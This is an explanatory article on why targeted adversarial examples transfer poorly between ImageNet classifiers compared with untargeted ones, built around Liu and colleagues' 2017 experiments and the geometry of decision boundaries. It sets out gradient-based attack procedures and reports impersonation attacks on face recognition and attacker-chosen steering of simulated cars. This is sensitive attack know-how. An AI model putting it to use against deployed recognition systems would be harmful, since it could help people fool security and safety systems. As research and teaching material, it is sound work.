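# Why targeted adversarial examples transfer poorly between models, and how attacking an ensemble of models helps

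## Adversarial examples, target labels and transfer between models

An adversarial example is an input altered within a small limit so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject uses photographs. A person still sees a dog in the altered picture, often without noticing any change, while an image classifier labels it a bus. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists 2004 work on attacking spam filters and dates effective methods against neural networks to 2013. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

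An adversarial example computed for one model often causes errors in other models too. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker compute an example on a model they have access to and use it against one whose internals are secret. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that examples meant to cause any error transfer easily between large image classifiers. They also found that examples meant to produce one particular wrong label almost never produce that label on a second model unless the attacker optimises against several models at once.

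### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the experiments in this field, has a list of 1,000. A neural network classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

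The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

The cross-entropy loss measures how far the network is from giving a particular label $t$. It is minus the logarithm of that label's probability:

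$$L(x, t) = -\log p_t(x)$$

The loss is about 0.11 if the network gives label $t$ a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss for the correct labels of many images. An attacker can use the same loss with a different label, though some later attacks replace it with the logit loss, which is the negative of the label's raw score.

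### Two conditions for success

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label, $x^*$ for the altered image and $f$ for the classifier. Liu and colleagues require in every case that the distance between $x$ and $x^*$ stay below a fixed bound, the perturbation budget, so that the true label of the picture does not change. They also assume that the classifier labels the original correctly, since otherwise there would be nothing to attack. Beyond that, the two kinds of attack have different success conditions:

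- An untargeted attack succeeds if $f(x^*) \neq y$. Any wrong label will do. (Liu and colleagues write "non-targeted".)
- A targeted attack succeeds if $f(x^*) = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label that the attacker fixed in advance.

Every image that meets the targeted condition also meets the untargeted one, but the reverse is not always true. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful. They point out that an attacker could get an untargeted example by running a targeted attack for each wrong label and keeping the result that needed the smallest change. With only two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", the two conditions are the same because there is only one wrong label to aim for. With 1,000 labels, any of 999 wrong labels satisfies the untargeted condition, but only one satisfies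 the targeted condition.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target label. Kurakin and colleagues observe that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting mistakes, they targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability for each image, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. Liu and colleagues manually chose a target for each image that was far in meaning from the true label. Two papers that both report "targeted" success may therefore describe attacks of quite different difficulty.

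### Computing the change

A neural network is differentiable, so anyone who has its weights can compute how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Together, these responses form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attack uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update the network.

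Kurakin and colleagues do this in many small steps. For a targeted attack, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big( x_k - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}( \nabla_x L(x_k, t) ) \big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at the current image and keeps only its sign for each pixel value. Every value then moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss for label $t$. If any value is now further from its original than the budget $\epsilon$, the clipping function moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. With a budget of 16 brightness levels, a value that began at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116. A value that began at 250 can end between 234 and 255, because 255 is the maximum brightness. The attacker then repeats these steps from the new image.

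An untargeted attack uses the true label $y$ in place of $t$ and a plus sign in place of the minus, so each step makes the correct answer less likely without favouring any particular wrong one. Other papers write the same loop in slightly different notation, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents it as projected gradient descent. The older fast gradient sign method is quicker because it takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that works.

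*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses settings that are typical today. The budget is 16/255 of the brightness range, and the step is a tenth of that. Untargeted attacks run for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300. These settings don't guarantee success, even on the model that supplied the gradients. The loop can end with an image that the model still labels correctly, or labels wrongly but not as $t$.

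### Two ways to measure the change

Papers on transfer limit or report the size of the alteration in two different ways. Liu and colleagues use the root mean square deviation (RMSD), on the scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 255:

$$\mathrm{RMSD}(x^*, x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x^*_i - x_i)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of values in the image, three per pixel for a colour photograph. RMSD is a kind of average, so it can be small even when a few values change a lot. Most later papers instead set a per-pixel limit, which caps the change to each value but not how many values change. A limit of 16/255 allows every value to move up or down by as much as 16 levels.

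No formula converts one measure into the other, but the RMSD can never exceed the largest single change. If every value in an image changes by exactly 16, both measures are 16. If one value in a hundred changes by 160 and the rest stay the same, the RMSD is still 16, but the largest change is ten times the limit. The images of Liu and colleagues have an average RMSD of about 23. An image with that RMSD must contain some changes larger than 16 levels, so it would break the limit that is now usual. If the older experiments show a higher success rate, the larger changes alone may explain part of the difference. Neither measure closely matches human eyesight, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is better.

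### Surrogates, victims and a worked example

The loop above needs gradients, so it needs the model's weights. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the model white-box and one with little or no knowledge black-box. A transfer attack uses a white-box attack on one model as a black-box attack on another. The attacker runs the loop on a surrogate model, whose internals are available, and then submits the finished image to the victim model, whose internals the attacker does not use. Some black-box attacks query the victim repeatedly and adjust the image based on its outputs, which takes fewer than a thousand queries with recent techniques, according to NIST. A pure transfer attack needs no queries before the real attempt. Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is unrelated to the target label.

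Suppose two classifiers sort images into four labels: dog, wolf, cat and bus. The attacker wants a photograph of a dog to be labelled "bus" and runs the targeted loop on the surrogate. The table gives invented logits for both models, with softmax probabilities in brackets.

| Label | Surrogate, original image | Surrogate, altered image | Victim, original image | Victim, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
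| dog (true) | 4 (0.84) | 1 (0.04) | 3 (0.78) | 1 (0.10) |
| wolf | 2 (0.11) | 1 (0.04) | 1 (0.10) | 3 (0.71) |
| cat | 1 (0.04) | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.10) | 1 (0.10) |
| bus (chosen) | −1 (0.01) | 4 (0.89) | −1 (0.01) | 1 (0.10) |

Both models label the original image correctly. On the surrogate, the attack lowers the loss for the attacker's chosen label, "bus", from 5.18 to 0.11 and makes it the top label. The victim labels the same altered image "wolf". Only the top label counts, so the image is a success for untargeted transfer, because "wolf" is wrong, but a failure for targeted transfer, because the label isn't "bus". The alteration did raise the victim's probability for "bus" nearly sevenfold, but "wolf" gained far more.

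### Counting transfer

The simplest measure over a set of images is the targeted success rate, which is the share of all the altered images to which the victim assigns the target label. Liu and colleagues call it the matching rate and compute it on 100 photographs that all their models classify correctly. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026) uses the same idea in its theory, which defines the targeted transfer probability as the chance that an unseen classifier's top label is the target, regardless of the result on the surrogate.

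Other definitions also depend on results from the surrogate. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that share few adversarial examples, uses a joint rate, which counts an image only if both models label the original correctly and both give the altered version the chosen label. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) objects that this rate mixes transfer with the accuracy of the models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. He prefers a conditional rate, the share of images that succeeded on the surrogate that also succeed on the victim. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines its "fooling rate" as a fraction of the examples that worked on the source model.

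Choosing between the joint and conditional rates can change which of two attacks ranks higher. Suppose both models classify the same 100 images correctly. One attack gets the chosen label on the surrogate for 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 also get it on the victim, so its joint rate is 10% and its conditional rate is 20%. A second attack succeeds on the surrogate for all 100 images and on the victim for 15, so both of its rates are 15%. The second attack is better for someone who only wants results on the victim, but the first has the higher rate of transfer in the strict sense. The two rates are nearly equal when an attack succeeds on the surrogate almost every time.

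### What an attacker gains from the chosen label

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues wore eyeglass frames printed with adversarial patterns to fool face-recognition networks. They distinguish dodging, an untargeted attack in which the system takes the wearer for anyone else, from impersonation, a targeted attack in which it takes the wearer for one specific person. Dodging is enough for someone who wants to get past a surveillance camera unrecognised or protect their privacy from one. Unlocking another person's laptop requires impersonation, because the system must identify the wearer as an authorised user. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to be easier. With full access to the networks, three of the researchers dodged recognition at least 80% of the time, but success at impersonation varied widely with the pairing of wearer and target. One wearer passed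 for the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of attempts, and another passed for the actor Clive Owen in about 16%.

Attacks on self-driving cars show a similar contrast. Earlier attacks mostly aimed to make the car crash or break a traffic rule, but in *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered simulated cars to a destination the attacker had chosen, succeeding on 34 of 39 routes. They used a conspicuous display on the back of another vehicle rather than a faint change to an image.

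Untargeted and targeted transfer therefore pose different risks to the owner of a model with secret weights. Untargeted transfer is enough to make the system unreliable, and it is all an attacker needs against a filter with only two labels. An outsider who wants the system to admit a particular person or report a particular object needs targeted transfer, because the model must assign one specific label to an image that was made without access to that model.

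## The 2017 experiment on single surrogate models

Liu and colleagues presented their study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. Researchers already knew that adversarial examples transfer, but they had mostly tested this on small datasets and counted any wrong label as a success. Liu and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and also counted how often a second model predicted the label the attacker had chosen.

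### Earlier transfer studies

The first transfer results came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with ten labels. To see whether transfer depends on shared training data, they split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. A network trained on one half misclassified only 5.9% of the examples made for a network of the same design trained on the other half. When they enlarged the changes to the images from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the brightness range, the figure rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors on 2.7% of images. Their attack aimed for a specified label on the first network, but they reported only whether the second network made an error.

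In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They altered MNIST digits to fool a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. One classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network on 84.6% of the images that both got wrong, and the other did so on 54.3%. The attack was untargeted, so no one had chosen the wrong labels in advance.

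Two papers from 2016 showed that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model and to commercial services. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misclassified 91.43% of the digits they had altered to fool a logistic regression model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues queried a network hosted by MetaMind and trained a substitute on the labels it returned. The hosted network then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using the substitute. Both papers measured only untargeted transfer.

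A dataset with ten labels is also a weak test of whether models share particular mistakes. Two fooled models that picked wrong labels at random would agree one time in nine, compared with one time in 999 on ImageNet.

### Five networks and 100 photographs

Liu and colleagues downloaded five networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet. Three were ResNets, which share one design and differ in depth (50, 101 and 152 layers). The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, have different designs. Each network correctly labels between 68% and 75% of ImageNet's validation images. Liu and colleagues randomly chose 100 test photographs from those that all five classify correctly.

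With the hand-picked target labels, the attack had to make a model classify an image of a viaduct as a window screen, a pug as a sea lion, broccoli as a hamster and a water buffalo as a rugby ball.

The attack started from each original photograph and ran 100 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. The targeted version minimised the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label. The untargeted version minimised $-\log(1 - p_y)$, which falls as the probability of the true label $y$ falls. Liu and colleagues controlled the size of the change through Adam's learning rate, with no explicit perturbation budget and the penalty on distance set to zero. A learning rate of 4 gave an average RMSD of about 23.

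Even untargeted attacks rarely transferred when the changes were smaller. With a learning rate of 0.125, the average RMSD was between 1.2 and 1.6. These nearly invisible changes always fooled the network they were made for, but the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of the images correctly.

### Any wrong label against the chosen label

Each network served as the surrogate in turn, with the other four as victims, making 20 pairs. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of untargeted examples that the victim misclassified. The second is the percentage of targeted examples that the victim classified as the chosen label.

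| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | 100 / 100 |

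Both attacks worked every time on the surrogate. On the other networks, the untargeted examples left accuracy between 5% and 39%, and caused errors about 80% of the time on average. The targeted examples produced the chosen label in 0% to 4% of cases. Over all 20 pairs, they succeeded in 31 of 2,000 attempts, or about 1.6%.

Untargeted examples made on one ResNet did not transfer more reliably to the other ResNets than to models with different designs. For example, those made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those made on either of the other ResNets. Similar design may matter more for targeted examples. These succeeded 2.5% of the time across the six pairs of ResNets, compared with 1.1% across the other fourteen pairs, and the ResNet pairs account for 15 of the 31 successes.

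### Larger changes, looser scoring, noise and single steps

To test whether the changes to the images had been too small for the chosen label to transfer, Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate until the average RMSD was about 31. Other networks then assigned the chosen label in 0% to 5% of cases, with 30 successes in 2,000 attempts, compared with 31 successes before the increase. Their ensemble examples also had an RMSD of about 30, so larger changes alone cannot explain why the ensemble method worked far better.

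In most cases, the chosen label didn't reach even the victim's top five. Counting an example as a success if the label was anywhere in the top five raised the highest rate for any pair from 4% to 11%, at the original RMSD of 23, but the average over the 20 pairs was about 4%. The difference between pairs is clearer on this measure. The rate was 8.5% from one ResNet to another and 2.6% for the remaining pairs, so the attack does move the chosen label up a little on networks that resemble the surrogate.

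As a baseline for both kinds of attack, Liu and colleagues added 100 random patterns of Gaussian noise to each photograph, which made 10,000 noisy images at each noise level. At an RMSD of about 23.6, the networks still labelled 67% to 86% of the images correctly, and the noise produced the target label in 0% of cases on every network. A targeted success rate of 1.6% is very low, but it is higher than noise achieves.

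Liu and colleagues also tried a one-step attack that moves the image a fixed distance along the gradient. Its untargeted examples transferred about as well as those made with Adam, and other networks classified 7% to 25% of them correctly. Its targeted examples were given the chosen label only 1% of the time on the surrogate and 0% to 2% of the time on other networks. They attribute this to the attack searching only along one line from the original image, where few of the 1,000 labels occur. This failure is weak evidence about transfer, because the targeted attack almost never succeeded even on the surrogate.

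### When two networks make the same mistake

Networks can make related errors even when a chosen label fails to transfer between them. Liu and colleagues took the untargeted examples made on VGG-16 and, for each pair of networks, looked at the images that both got wrong. The two networks gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of these cases, with GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 agreeing least often and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 most often. Liu and colleagues call this the "same mistake effect" and found similar rates with one-step attacks.

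If all 999 wrong labels were equally likely, two networks would agree by chance 0.1% of the time. Chance agreement is higher than that because a few labels turn up repeatedly. VGG-16 gave "jigsaw puzzle" to 15% of the images, and ResNet-50 gave it to 12%. If those choices were independent, the two networks would agree on this label for about 1.8% of images ($0.15 \times 0.12$), and the other common labels would add little. The two networks actually agreed in 23% of the cases where both were wrong, so a shared preference for a few labels explains only a small part of their agreement.

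The figures for VGG-16 also allow a direct comparison with the targeted attack. VGG-16 misclassified all 100 of the untargeted examples made on it, so the percentages convert into counts of images:

| Victim | Same wrong label as VGG-16, untargeted attack | Chosen label, targeted attack on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 15 | 2 |
| ResNet-101 | 15 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 16 | 1 |

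The targeted and untargeted attacks used the same photographs and surrogate, and made changes of similar size. The victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate about eleven times as often when the attack left the choice of label open as when the attacker chose it in advance (65 cases against 6). Networks therefore share some wrong labels for a given image, but an attacker who picks a label without regard to the image will rarely pick one of them.

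*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger study, covering 289,244 untargeted examples that had transferred between seven networks. In 71% of cases, the victim's wrong label was already among its top five predictions for the unaltered photograph. Victims gave another canine label to about 85% of the examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines. These labels are closer to the original than "jigsaw puzzle", probably because Ozbulak and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, while Liu and colleagues ran all 100 iterations. In both studies, the victim's wrong label depends heavily on the photograph and on the victim.

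Even very similar networks do not always make the same mistake. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) checked whether the victim's errors matched the surrogate's wrong label, using three datasets with ten labels each. Most did, but on one dataset a one-step targeted attack caused a different mistake in around 20% of cases, even when the two networks had the same design and initial weights. Larger changes to the images increased the number of matching errors without reducing the number of different ones. Matches are much easier to get on these datasets than on ImageNet because each image has only nine possible wrong labels.

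### How much weight the numbers can bear

A hundred photographs is a small sample. Take a pair with 2 successes in 100, such as VGG-16 to ResNet-50. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the true success rate $p$ at which two or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k} = 0.025$$

This gives $p \approx 7.0\%$. The same reasoning for two or more successes gives a lower end of about 0.2%, so the true rate for that pair could be several times higher or lower than 2%. The interval runs from about 1% to 10% for 4 successes, and from 0% to 3.6% for 0 successes. These intervals overlap too much for us to rank individual pairs by targeted transfer.

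The difference between untargeted and targeted transfer is still clear. The weakest untargeted result in the table, 61 errors in 100, has a confidence interval of roughly 51% to 71%, far above the interval for any targeted result. Pooling all 20 pairs gives a targeted success rate of about 1.6%, or 31 successes in 2,000 trials. This estimate is more precise than one from a single pair, but less precise than 2,000 independent trials would give, because every pair uses the same 100 photographs and target labels. A few easy combinations of photograph and label could account for many of the successes.

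The choice of targets probably lowered the success rate. If transferred errors tend to fall on labels that the victim already ranks high, a nearby target, such as another breed for a photograph of a dog, would sometimes succeed by accident. Hand-picked distant targets remove most of these accidental successes. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an attacker can impose an arbitrary label, but its success rates do not apply to easy targets. A random target would often be distant too, since most of the 999 wrong labels have little to do with any given photograph. Later papers separate such cases. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), for example, reports separate results for random targets and the most difficult targets.

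In other respects, the conditions favoured the attacker. All five networks had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet labels, and three of them shared a design. Someone attacking an unknown commercial system could not count on either advantage.

The low rates also depend on the attack. Liu and colleagues stopped after 100 iterations because the loss on the surrogate had converged, but that loss need not track success on a victim. According to Gu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer by stopping their attacks too early. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) finds that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, the logit loss transfers the chosen label much more often than cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues had 1 success in 100 with that pair. The range of 0% to 4% therefore describes what cross-entropy and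 100 steps of Adam achieved on distant targets, and a better attack on a single surrogate can exceed it.

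## The geometric explanation, aligned boundaries and nearly orthogonal gradients

Liu and colleagues looked for a reason for the difference between untargeted and targeted transfer in the geometry of their five networks. An image with $N$ colour values is a point in a space of $N$ dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the borders of these regions are its decision boundaries. An attack moves the point across a border. The measurements that Liu and colleagues made support an argument in four steps:

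1. The region where a model gives the true label has a similar border in different models.
2. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as it leaves that region, and many directions lead out of it.
3. The region of one chosen label is small, and its position differs between models.
4. A point inside the chosen label's region for one model is therefore usually outside that region for another.

Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the regions of input space that surrogate $A$ and victim $B$ assign to the true label, and let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the regions they assign to the target label. An altered image $x^*$ transfers as an untargeted example if $x^* \notin R_B$, and as a targeted one if $x^* \in T_B$. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ nearly coincide, a point well outside one is probably outside the other. This does not determine whether $T_A$ and $T_B$ overlap, because each fills only a small part of the space outside the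 true-label regions.

### Slices through one photograph

To show the regions, Liu and colleagues took a photograph $x$ of an anemone fish and chose two orthogonal directions, the gradient direction of VGG-16 ($\delta_1$) and a random one ($\delta_2$). For each point $(u, v)$ on a plane, they plotted the label that each network gave the image $x + u\delta_1 + v\delta_2$.

In all five networks, the true label occupies a central area around the photograph, and the five borders nearly coincide. The area is narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a smaller change along this gradient is enough to make all five networks mislabel the image. VGG-16 also gives a wrong label in a small hole inside its true-label area. The other networks have no such hole, so an example there would fool only VGG-16. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly why very small changes rarely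 transfer.

Just outside the border, the networks' labels still partly agree. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label is "orange" for all three ResNets, which fits their tendency to make the same mistakes under untargeted attack. Further out, the labels differ between networks, even among the ResNets. The plane contains 9 labels for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet, so at least 979 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels are missing for each network.

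A slice is exact for the points it contains. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also keeps the true distances between them, whereas projecting the whole space onto a plane would distort them. But a single plane through one photograph, in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, cannot show that a label is absent near the photograph. In fact, the chosen labels must have been close by, because the targeted attack reached them on the surrogate for all 100 photographs.

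A short calculation explains how the plane can miss them. Suppose a targeted example lies at distance $r$ from the photograph. A plane through the photograph in two random directions typically comes no closer to the example than

$$r\sqrt{1 - 2/N}$$

With $N$ around 150,000, this is less than 0.001% below $r$, so even the plane's closest point to the example is barely closer than the photograph itself. The small number of labels in a slice therefore matters more for one-step attacks, which stay on a single line, than for an attack that can change direction at each of 100 steps.

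The appearance of a slice depends heavily on the directions chosen. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, started from a picture of a biplane and optimised both directions so that the points labelled "laptop" formed the letters AGI and the points labelled "turtle" formed a tortoise. The number of separate patches in a slice can also mislead, because patches may connect outside the plane. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) presents evidence that any two points with the same label are joined by a continuous path that stays in that label's region.

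### How well the true-label borders agree

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how closely the decision boundaries of different models agree over whole test sets. They trained a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST digits and on a collection of Android malware. From each test input, they moved in a fixed direction until a model's prediction changed, then compared the distances for different models. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. This held for adversarial directions, random directions and directions toward a real example with another label.

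Along adversarial directions, the first of two neural networks had a decision boundary 1.64 units from the digit on average, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32 units. A change only slightly larger than the minimum needed to fool the first network would therefore usually fool the second as well.

Models do not always learn similar boundaries. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this difference, but a quadratic model can use it to identify the digit perfectly. Small changes still fooled each model, but neither model's adversarial examples transferred to the other. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred.

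The five networks of Liu and colleagues are all convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and this probably made their borders more alike. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared networks on planes drawn through three images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with ten labels. Two training runs of the same ResNet gave the same label at about 84% of points. Different convolutional designs divided the planes into very similar regions, while vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, divided them substantially differently. The planes extend from one picture to another, which is much further than an attacker may move, so they are indirect evidence about the space within a perturbation budget.

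Training a network to imitate others does not guarantee that their decision boundaries will match. Somepalli and colleagues found that imitation usually makes a network's regions more like its teacher's. But in *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), a student network trained on the outputs of several teachers predicted the true label in a small, almost circular region, while the teachers' regions were large and irregular. One-step attacks computed on the student still transferred well. Many-step attacks, which move further from the original photograph, did worse than attacks computed on the ensemble of teachers.

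### How many directions lead out

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions lead from an input to an error. Their method looks for directions that are at right angles to one another but all partly aligned with the gradient. If $k$ such directions each have a cosine of $\alpha$ with the gradient, the squares of the cosines cannot add up to more than 1, so

$$k\alpha^2 \leq 1, \qquad k \leq 1/\alpha^2$$

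For example, up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built the largest possible set, moved a fixed distance in each direction and counted how many of the altered digits fooled each network. They also tested random mixtures of the directions.

| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the victim |
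|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Two convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair. The convolutional pair, which is closer in design to ImageNet classifiers, shared only about two. An MNIST image has just 784 values, and the changes were large. A change of length 5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is an RMSD of about 46 levels, twice that of Liu and colleagues. The attacks were also untargeted, so a direction counted as shared even if the two networks gave different wrong labels. These figures therefore do not measure how far the regions of a chosen label overlap.

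Paiton and colleagues also found that Tramèr and colleagues clipped out-of-range pixel values after adding each perturbation, which changes the perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly perpendicular. So 25 is not a sound estimate of a dimension, although many different perturbations did fool both networks.

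Paiton and colleagues' method keeps pixels in range and directions perpendicular during the search. It found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images before they stopped the search. For a normally trained network, moving a distance of 0.5 (an RMSD of only 2.3 brightness levels) along any of the first ten directions caused an error on every image. Many directions therefore lead out of the true-label region, but Paiton and colleagues studied each network separately and did not count how many directions two networks share.

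Many directions lead to a wrong label within the budget, but most do not. A model usually still predicts the true label after random noise is added, because the decision boundary is much further away in a random direction.

### Where the chosen label lies

The evidence that each label's region is small and lies in a different place in each model is weaker than the evidence on true-label borders. Paiton and colleagues found that a few wrong labels dominate the surroundings of an image. They measured the spread of labels by entropy, which would be about 2.2 or more if all nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10 were equally common. In normally trained networks, it ranged from 1.01 around cars to 1.79 around trucks. Their search took the nearest error each time, so the rarer labels may just lie further from the image.

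Fort's work suggests that any chosen label occurs in a huge number of places around an image. He found single perturbations that gave a different chosen label to each of about a hundred images at once. Assuming for simplicity that each label is equally likely at each place, forcing $n$ images to chosen labels out of $C$ requires about $C^n$ places around each image, which is $10^{300}$ for 100 images and 1,000 labels. This estimate is rough, and the perturbations were larger than usual budgets allow. Still, a targeted attack may have many possible end points on the surrogate, and the victim may share only some of them.

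For another slice, Liu and colleagues computed a targeted example of the anemone fish on an ensemble of all five networks except ResNet-101, and drew a plane through the photograph and this example. The chosen label's regions line up well in the four networks of the ensemble. ResNet-101 also gives the chosen label in a much smaller area with almost the same centre. The regions of different networks can therefore overlap, at least in a place selected by attacking four networks together. The third step of the argument should claim only that an attack on one surrogate seldom ends where the regions overlap, not that the regions are wholly separate.

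Mismatched regions also cause trouble for attackers who combine a surrogate with queries to the victim. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes directions that lead to the chosen label in the victim but to a different label in the surrogate. Its attack handles these directions by temporarily targeting whatever label the surrogate gives there.

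Some target labels are much easier to reach than others, and different victims often share the same easy ones. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to attack five networks trained on the 100 labels of CIFAR-100. Attacks targeting "bicycle" succeeded 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the victim, while those targeting "road" succeeded only 15% to 27% of the time. Of the five targets listed, "road" was the hardest for every victim. We would not expect this if each network placed its label regions arbitrarily.

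### How orthogonal the gradients are

Liu and colleagues also reported that the gradients of different networks are almost orthogonal (at right angles). For each photograph, they computed the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. The cosine averaged 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and each of the other networks, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and each ResNet. A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of about 87.7 degrees.

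In a space with many dimensions, however, random directions are nearly orthogonal too. The cosine between two of them averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$. Liu and colleagues do not state the input size, but Fort gives the usual one for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each:

$$N = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \approx 0.0026$$

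An average cosine of 0.04 is about fifteen times the typical random cosine, and 0.01 is about four times. If the networks had used images of 299 by 299 pixels, the typical random cosine would be 0.0019, which makes little difference to the comparison. Averaging over 100 photographs would lower the typical random cosine to about 0.0003.

In real gradients, neighbouring pixels and colour channels tend to vary together, which makes larger cosines more likely by chance than they would be between random directions. But chance would produce negative values about as often as positive ones, and the averages for all ten pairs of networks are positive, so the small component the gradients share is very unlikely to be an accident.

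Even a small shared component can matter when the change to the image is large. If an attacker moves a distance $r$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx r \, \lVert g_B \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g_B$ is the victim's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. At an RMSD of 23.5 and a cosine of 0.04, this is the effect of moving 0.94 brightness levels along the victim's own gradient. At a cosine of 0.02 it is 0.47 levels, and for random noise about 0.06 levels in either direction. Attacks with an RMSD of only 1.2 to 1.6 always fooled the network they were made for, so the shared component is large enough to be part of the reason that untargeted examples transfer. The estimate is rough, because the gradient changes considerably over such a distance.

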